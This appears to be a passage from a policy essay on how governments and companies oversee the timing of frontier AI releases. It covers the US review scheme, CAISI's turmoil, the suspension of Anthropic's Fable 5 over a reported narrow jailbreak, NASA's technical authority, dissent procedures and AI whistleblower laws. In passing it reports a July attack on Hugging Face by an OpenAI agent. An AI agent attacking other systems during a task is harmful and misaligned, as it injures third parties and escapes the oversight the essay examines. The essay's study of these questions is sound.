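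Trump had the authority to choose the shorter period, and he chose it before anyone had tested a model under the scheme, so he did not change a finding. An overseer may also properly weigh how delay would affect competition with China. But Trump did not explain in those remarks what the agencies would have to leave out if they lost 60 days, and the signed order contains no explanation either.

The simple model of testing time shows what the right length of testing depends on. The table uses the same figures as the earlier example: a 10% chance of a serious hazard and a cost of $5 million for each week of waiting. Here, the hazard is one that the company's own tests have missed. Costs are in millions of dollars.

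| Harm if the hazard reaches the public | Speed of testing | Best length | Total cost at 30 days | Total cost at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | As in the earlier example | 32 days | 33 | 64 |
| $10 billion | As in the earlier example | 64 days | 139 | 66 |
| $10 billion | Half as fast | 110 days | 364 | 104 |

The objectors are right that 90 days would be a needless delay if $1 billion is at stake, but 30 days is much too short if the figure is $10 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth, and it probably differs between models, which is an argument against setting the same maximum for all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists possible gaps in the scheme, including a review too short to identify risks, developers who decline to take part, and a narrow definition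 of the models covered.

The order also bars the use of its provisions on advanced models as authority for a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the voluntary scheme did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that the order was open-ended and that officials would use it to control far more than security.

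### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a framework that agencies had to design with the companies by 1 August. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration decided not to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, so outsiders know about it from people who attended briefings.

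Sources told Axios that the Trump administration's AI framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Neither condition is clearly defined, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the 30-day review, the government must limit its employees' access to a model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration take part.

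These restrictions protect valuable models from theft, but testers may complete less work in 30 days as a result, as outside evaluators do when a company caps their use of a model. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models that were nearly ready for release, so the tests will apply to something close to the product people use. But a company that learns of a hazard days before its planned launch has little time to fix it.

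Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because companies cannot withdraw them after release, which makes testing them beforehand more important. The administration may have reasoned that Chinese developers would keep publishing open models anyway, and that a review would burden only their American competitors.

Even the companies taking part in the process have trouble consulting the rules. They had proposed changes to a draft, but when the White House presented the final version in early August, it did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Companies have since relied largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The final version also had no process for companies to report publicly on harm that models cause before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent in July. In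 October, the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework itself was still unpublished on 13 October.

Governments have good reason to classify the tests themselves, since an attacker could learn from them, but that reason doesn't apply to the review procedure. If the standard for passing a review is secret, outsiders can't tell whether an overseer relaxed it after a bad result.

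### The testers at CAISI

The US government already had specialists in testing AI models at a Commerce Department centre. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one eighth of what UK AISI gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. At the prices the evaluator Chris Canal quoted for unpublished software flaws, a single demanding cybersecurity test would use up 10% to 20% of its annual budget.

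The centre lost two directors in four months. In April, the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says the White House had only just realised he had worked there. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), however, reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on someone else.

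Past employment at a company whose models the centre tests is a conflict of interest. But most people who have built the most advanced models did so at a few companies, so excluding everyone who has worked at one would leave few technical candidates. The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts at the time, which makes it harder to know whether it objected to the conflict of interest or to the company.

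Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary and a new director would follow within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director and was still in the role when the Associated Press published its story in November.

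By then, the centre had also stopped publishing reports on its reviews of AI models. Officials had told it to pause them while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The reports had not resumed five months after the order. A pause of a few weeks would have been easy to defend, because the order had just classified the government's cyber tests and agencies had to work out which findings were safe to release.

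Some of the lost reports had little to do with American secrets. In a letter of 30 June, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd pointed out that the centre had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd supported the administration's wider security policy and wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, so his objection is more telling than a political opponent's would be.

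In October, the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials to report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that two anonymous former government officials had described an informal version of the arrangement, in which the centre's officials were asked to report to a White House office.

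Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Even before the change, the centre answered to a political appointee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who discussed a release with Altman in person. The testers now have fewer managers between them and the officials who make AI policy, so a warning may reach those officials sooner, but it will also be easier for the officials to ask the testers to change it.

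If the centre has gained standing, outsiders should see it get a larger budget, a permanent director and permission to publish. By early November it had none of these, which is evidence against the optimistic reading so far, although the new arrangement was only weeks old.

None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result at the centre or asked for a change. They describe dismissals, silence and a new chain of command, all of which would make such interference easier to carry out and harder to detect. When testers can't publish, the companies they test can also choose which of their conclusions to repeat. In July, the public learned from an Anthropic statement, reported by The Free Press Journal, that the centre's researchers had found the company's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

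### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, a model launched earlier that month, and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. The company complied by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak. A report from Amazon had apparently prompted the directive.

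A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that administration officials were worried users could get past safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all companies would stop almost every release.

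The two sides also blamed each other for the breakdown in talks. In Axios's *"They screwed us"* (2026), a White House official said that "our hands were tied" and that Anthropic communicated badly. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick saying that officials had spent the time making sure the model had "alignment" with US interests, a word that could refer to either safety or politics. Anthropic added new safeguards before restoring access. The company says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and thought highly of both.

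If that account is accurate, the 18 days without Fable 5 achieved little. But it is fairer to judge the decision by what officials knew on 12 June. They apparently had a single report of a narrow weakness in a model that government testers had already examined. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold. Officials may have had other evidence that they could not disclose, but on the public evidence this looks more like a needless delay than a premature release that the government caught in time.

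Anthropic's history with the administration makes the motive harder to judge. The Pentagon had been trying since February to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated. If officials had published a threshold before the launch, observers could have checked whether Fable 5 crossed it instead of guessing whether officials disliked the company.

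The government treated OpenAI similarly, but less severely. OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month, and expected at most a staggered release. On 26 June it launched the model to only about 20 partners, with the government approving each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and would use the preview for further testing. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users. Altman had already told staff much the same in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration agreed to a general release on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch.

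This delay was better managed than the one at Anthropic. Officials acted before the public had the model, so no customer lost a service they relied on, and a small group of real users could reveal problems while the damage was still limited. But officials did not publish what concerned them or what result would settle it, so outsiders cannot judge whether 12 days was too long or too short.

### American tests before British ones

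In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the request came from the national cyber director's office. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it for now.

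A senior US official gave two reasons for the policy. The first was to secure American systems before foreign partners got the models. That is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in software, since each additional organisation with access could leak or misuse it. The second was "because they're American companies", which has no bearing on safety. The official also said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. But UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June, so the official's claim can be true only if American testers had gone first.

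Testing in sequence also delays the launch or reduces the evidence about the model. If a company plans to launch in 30 days and American testers use all 30, it must postpone the launch or release the model without British tests. The request therefore gave priority to the American centre, which had about an eighth of the money and whose results the public could not read. If both institutes tested the model at the same time under the same security rules, the company would wait no longer and each team could catch what the other missed.

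The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment. The reversal came less than three weeks after the request became public, but this timing does not show that publicity caused it.

### Who could contest these delays

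Anthropic and OpenAI publicly objected to the restrictions on their models but complied. Neither had an obvious way to appeal. The executive order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that developers have little ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered, because the evidence is classified and the standard is undefined.

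The June directive rested on export controls, not on the executive order. The companies complied quickly, although the directive's legal basis was questionable. A Harvard Law Review essay calls export regulations a strained fit for this purpose. The government could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered their parameters came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. However, Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the rules that normally let people challenge agency decisions in court.

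Even with a strong case, a company would have practical reasons not to sue. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, while the maker of the Menaflex knee implant waited more than three years for a court to rule that the FDA had withdrawn the implant's clearance unlawfully. A company that wins may also need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Companies that need this goodwill may keep quiet about a needless delay, or accept a lenient review without telling anyone.

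Other people affected by the delays had even less say. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it switched off. These people got no notice or hearing. UK AISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it could not demand Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. The British government could only raise the matter with the US government.

Commentators on the left and the right concluded that the voluntary system had become compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a de facto system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need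 the power to hold back a dangerous model, but urges Congress to make that power subject to disclosure requirements and court review. Anthropic took nearly the same position in its June statement, supporting a power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

A president who can delay one company's model without explanation could use the same power to approve another's early. The Center for American Progress raises this possibility, imagining a president who favours a company in which his family has invested, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. The lack of rules should worry both people who fear premature releases and people who fear needless delays.

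### Military testing

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee tests of military equipment under realistic conditions and report on them to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. His memorandum cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work, and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year.

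The army, navy and air force run most operational tests themselves, while this office approves their plans and reports on the results. That gives some support to Hegseth's claim of duplication. But it also means the cut reduced the staff who check the services' work, and each service has an interest in the weapons it is buying. The law forbids full production of a major weapon before operational testing is complete. Because AI software has no production line, that rule offers little protection against its hasty use.

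Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where models do not reliably do what people intend. In June, three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The systems they adopt must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service.

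Hegseth's argument resembles the minister's in an epidemic. If an enemy already has a useful tool, soldiers may die while their own side tests its version. The argument is also consistent with his support for tighter limits on commercial models, since he wanted to keep powerful AI from adversaries and get it to American forces quickly. But it weighs the risk of delay against the risk of using a faulty system, and both need to be measured. The Congressional Research Service describes the June memorandum without assessing whether faster adoption leaves enough time for testing. To assess that, an independent evaluator would need to know which AI systems the armed forces put into use before completing operational testing, and what faults they discovered afterwards. Much of that information is likely to be classified.

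## Arrangements that protect technical judgment

Specialists are easier to pressure when the person who wants an early release also pays them, promotes them or decides who hears their objections. Governments and companies have tried various ways to reduce that power. One is a separate chain of command for technical judgment. NASA has the longest experience with this arrangement, which it set up after losing two crews.

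### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, but did so more slowly in the cold. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

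Booster managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice. They had some reason to, because hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the danger. But one Marshall official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another complained that NASA would have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund withdrew his objection. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

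NASA normally made the company show that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening the managers reversed the burden of proof. Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held. When evidence is thin, whoever has the burden of proof usually loses, so by reversing it the managers in effect decided to launch.

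Boisjoly accepted that managers may overrule an engineer. But the officials in charge of the launch did not know that engineers had objected. The head of Marshall's shuttle office had decided not to tell them, and the booster manager had waived a formal launch restriction for six consecutive flights without their knowledge. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known about the 53°F limit. The schedule made such objections unwelcome. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had projected 24 flights a year by 1990 without providing the resources, and that even the nine it flew in 1985 strained the programme.

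### Columbia's schedule

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters, but safety staff elsewhere still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one flight in ten, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a piece hit one of the boosters. A technical group asked NASA to classify the loss as an anomaly, which would have required engineers to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers refused and asked instead for an explanation, due after the next launch. They then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight as well.

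NASA hoped to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress by launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. In late 2002, meeting that date required preparing ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date, like the clocks in Boeing's conference room. Senior managers told the accident investigators that there was no undue pressure to meet the date, but many of their staff disagreed, and the investigators believed the staff.

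The schedule cannot explain the whole mistake, because NASA had been flying with foam losses since the early 1980s. But it does help explain the decision of October 2002, when managers broke with their practice of classifying every known foam loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly.

### Technical authority at NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and approve any exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and its staff would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up, then reorganised it in 2006 into three lines of authority, for engineering, safety and health. Programme managers still make most decisions, but specialists in these lines report to people outside the programme and can take a disagreement, level by level,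 to the NASA administrator.

Schedule pressure still returned quickly. In July 2005, on the first shuttle flight after the Columbia disaster, a slab of foam about a metre long broke off Discovery's tank and narrowly missed the shuttle. Two independent review teams said schedule pressure had contributed, according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*.

Before the following flight, in mid-2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam could still come off another part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would crowd the remaining flights together before the shuttle's retirement. Discovery returned safely, which is weak evidence that he was right. The procedure still worked far better than it had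 for Challenger, because the person with formal authority heard the objection from the specialists themselves, gave reasons for rejecting it and took responsibility in public.

### The Starliner flight

Starliner was a harder case because Boeing, the contractor, owned the capsule and knew much more about it than NASA did. In June 2024, Starliner carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the capsule could not dock until the crew and controllers recovered four of them.

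Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights. Tests before 2019 had suggested that the thrusters might exceed their approved temperature limits. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigators found that the agency had accepted the risk for the crewed flight without settling whether they would. Ground tests might have settled this, so the launch was probably premature, although investigators had still not found the root cause of the failures in early 2026.

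Staff worked under strain for years because the Starliner launch always seemed close. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the official launch date was less than six months away. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). NASA also badly wanted a second company, besides SpaceX, that could carry astronauts, and Aerospace America reports that managers at times put this aim ahead of technical concerns about Starliner.

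NASA was more cautious about the return. It brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts waited months for a SpaceX flight. Officials described the decision as unanimous. According to The Space Review, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, recalled that there had been nothing to dissent from, because most people wanted more work done before they decided. The programme's manager said the discussions had been tense but not heated.

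The investigators' interviews with 66 people were less reassuring. Technical teams said they lacked time to analyse data between meetings. Some interviewees saw the optimism of Boeing and programme staff as lobbying, and one compared disagreeing to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that Boeing should have had to show the capsule was safe, but that NASA instead had to show it was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had been in the same position 38 years earlier. So specialists can have an independent chain of command and still find it hard to object in a meeting. Outsiders can also miss the problem. Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* reports that NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created, had commended the agency's handling of the mission.

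A year later, the panel was more critical. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), it said technical authority requires independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. NASA's rules mostly address the first condition, independence. Its fixed-price contract with Boeing weakened the third, resources, because NASA had agreed to supervise lightly and so lacked the knowledge to "confidently certify" the spacecraft, as Isaacman put it in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Budget cuts may weaken it further. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that they will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. A separate budget stops protecting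 specialists if someone cuts it, as Hegseth did at the Pentagon's test office.

Managers also avoided an independent inquiry for months by not classing the flight as a mishap. NASA classed it as one only in February 2026, when it put the cost at about $200 million. The panel now wants the agency to require timely mishap declarations, according to NASA. Isaacman declined to keep announcing launch dates that the programme could not meet. By June, the next Starliner flight, which will carry no crew, was possibly still a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

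### Protection from dismissal

An overseer who cannot outvote a specialist may still be able to fire one. A 1935 US Supreme Court decision let Congress bar the president from removing the leaders of some agencies except for causes such as neglect of duty. President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, without citing such a cause. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision.

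The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises that power must be removable at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. That is a good argument for letting a president decide how much risk a country should accept, since voters can punish a president who gets it wrong, but a poor one for giving a president control over technical judgments such as whether a reactor's pipes will crack.

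The ruling changes little at the FDA or CAISI, whose heads never had this protection. It matters more for safety commissions, including one that protects people from unsafe products such as toys (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Trump had already dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025.

The law is unsettled for the people who test products or review evidence. The Court did not decide whether a president may directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint, or what its reasoning means for ordinary civil servants. The dissenting justices predicted "chaos" in the lower courts. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*,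 describes that ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let the governor it fired argue her case.

Congress can still set rules for how agencies make decisions, even where it can no longer restrict firings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of agency procedure. Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the other party. These rules would make it harder for a president to force a decision through, but they would also delay approvals of safe products and let a president paralyse an agency by leaving its seats empty. Requiring agencies to publish their specialists' findings before each decision would avoid both problems, but a president might well veto that requirement.

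### Dissent procedures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has one of the most developed dissent procedures. An employee who disagrees with an official position can file a differing professional opinion. Managers appoint a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the issue, and the employee may propose one of them. The panel advises a senior manager, who makes the decision, and the employee can appeal it to the agency's executive director. The employee may ask the NRC to publish the file.

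Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, took a case through every stage. In 2008, the plant's owner discovered an earthquake fault just offshore. The owner's later analysis suggested that several nearby faults could shake the plant harder than the limit its original licence set for a safe shutdown. The owner and the NRC relied instead on a separate 1970s study, which had found that the plant could withstand a stronger earthquake on another fault. Peck argued that the licence did not allow them to rely on that study, and that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed that they met the licence's stricter test.

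Peck filed the opinion in July 2013. The panel rejected his argument, a senior manager agreed with the panel in May 2014, and the executive director denied his appeal that September. By then, the Associated Press had obtained the opinion and reported on it. The reactors ran throughout the 14-month process. The two sides disagreed less about the size of the earthquake than about which standard applied. The NRC published the file, so anyone can read their reasons.

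Few people file differing professional opinions. Peck's was only the second of 2013, at an agency with several thousand employees. The number may be low because staff trust the agency's decisions or because they have given up on changing them. Most disagreements probably end earlier, in conversation or in a simpler procedure that lets staff decline to sign a document and attach their reasons.

At the FDA, each centre first tries to resolve its own scientific disputes. A specialist who loses can appeal to an agency-wide board under the chief scientist, which advises the commissioner. In July 2016, Ellis Unger, a senior official in the drug centre, appealed against the centre's plan to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys boys' muscles and kills most patients young. The main trial had only 12 patients. Janet Woodcock, who then ran the centre, thought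 the drug raised the level of a missing muscle protein enough to make a benefit reasonably likely, while Unger considered the increase far too small. The board criticised Woodcock's role and the evidence, but Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to her judgment, and the FDA approved the drug in September.

Unger and Peck both lost, but only Unger's appeal delayed the decision he objected to. The FDA waited about two months before approving the drug, a serious delay for boys who were losing the ability to walk. An agency could limit the delay by setting a deadline for the appeal. If the product stays in use during an appeal, as Diablo Canyon did, managers have no reason to hurry. Neither procedure takes the final decision away from the agency's own leaders, so an overseer at the top can always prevail. The specialist does receive a written answer, which the Menaflex reviewers never got.

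### Whistleblower law for AI staff

Employees who do not trust their company's procedure for raising concerns can go to the authorities, if the law protects them. Laws written to protect AI staff are very recent.

| Law | Status | Who it protects | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
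| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody specifically; staff rely on the state's general labour law | Public bodies and supervisors, under the general law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Bill, introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Regulators, Congress, people inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants | Company channels, authorities and, in some cases, the public |

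SB 53 protects employees who report a concern if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

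Cutting a test from three weeks to three days does not in itself violate SB 53. But the law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee could report a company that skipped tests its framework had promised. A company could leave employees very little to report by committing only to "appropriate" testing in its framework.

The California law does not cover contractors, which leaves out most external testers, and it does not protect people who go to journalists or campaign groups. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed of a kind of disclosure that the law would probably not protect, however serious the concern behind it.

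The European directive goes further because it can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act on a report or the public faces imminent danger. But it applies only to breaches of law, so like SB 53, it is weak where the rules on testing are vague. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise to protect whistleblowers and to give enough resources to the people who oversee risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

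It is too early to know whether AI staff will use these protections. All of them help mainly after the employer has retaliated, and a tester who wins in court two years later may still struggle to find work at the few companies that build such models.

### Minimum testing times

A fixed minimum prevents an overseer from shortening the testing window below a set length. Aviation has had one for decades. Before the FAA certifies most new designs, the manufacturer must fly the aircraft for at least 150 hours to show that its equipment works reliably, or 300 hours if it has a new type of turbine engine. The two-month follow-up for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 was a similar rule. But the 737 MAX met the FAA's flight-hour requirement, and nobody used those hours to test how ordinary pilots would handle MCAS when a sensor failed.

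The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which expects companies to assess risks throughout a model's life and in proportion to the danger. It asks them to give evaluators adequate time to design, run and analyse their tests, and suggests at least 20 business days as enough for most risks. Because this figure is a benchmark for judging adequacy, companies can run shorter tests if they can defend them.

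The simple model of testing time gives a rough estimate of the effect of a firm minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks. For the overseer who felt only a fifth of the harm, the minimum would cut the total cost of the riskier product by $23 million, from $57 million to about $34 million. It would add about $3 million to the $20 million cost of the safer product, which that overseer would not have tested at all. The rule would therefore save money overall if more than about one product in ten were risky. A minimum that applied only to AI models with dangerous abilities would save more, provided that somebody other than the overseer decided which models those were.

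Companies could meet a minimum testing period without giving testers more useful time by handing over an early version of the model or limiting how much testers can use it. They might also fix the launch date so firmly that nobody can act on the results. Rules on access and on which version must be tested matter as much as the number of days.

The EU code also requires independent outside evaluations. Technology's Legal Edge notes that this requirement survived earlier discussions about removing it. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly by comparing their scores on standard tests, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption makes sense for minor updates, but similar scores may hide a difference in behaviour, such as the one that led OpenAI to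 cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The second could reward a company for looking too late, since good evaluators are scarce and it may well find none available a week before launch. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, although the AI Act's own obligations still apply to it.

### Committees that can stop a release

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that included its chief executive, Altman. He left the committee that September, when it became an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Unlike the Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can overrule, the committee can delay a launch until the company has dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would remain under its non-profit foundation. Kolter sits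 on the foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. The committee may have insisted on cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, approved the cancellation afterwards, or had no part in it.

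An earlier committee, the joint Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft, was supposed to approve important new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had approved it. The test went ahead without the board's members, so Microsoft did not have to overrule them. A committee can stop only the releases it knows about, and companies now run powerful models internally for months before any launch.

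Even a board with full legal power may be unable to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days, with most of those directors gone. Employees and investors had much of the real authority over the company. Directors who consider blocking a valuable launch will remember the dispute, even though it did not concern one particular release.

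Anthropic took a different approach with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. The trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, so it influences releases mainly through the people it puts on the board. The trustees' role in the company's November 2026 pause is unclear. They have never publicly opposed the company's leaders over a release, so nobody yet knows how independent they would remain in such a dispute.

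## Arrangements that make delay answerable

Rules that stop an overseer from hurrying specialists also protect specialists who are too slow. Patients, economists and engineers have complained about slow reviewers for decades, and several of the resulting remedies could apply to anyone who asks for more testing time.

### The drug lag

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of drugs with new active ingredients had since fallen from more than 40 a year to about 16. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many drugs reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States, a gap that became known as the drug lag.

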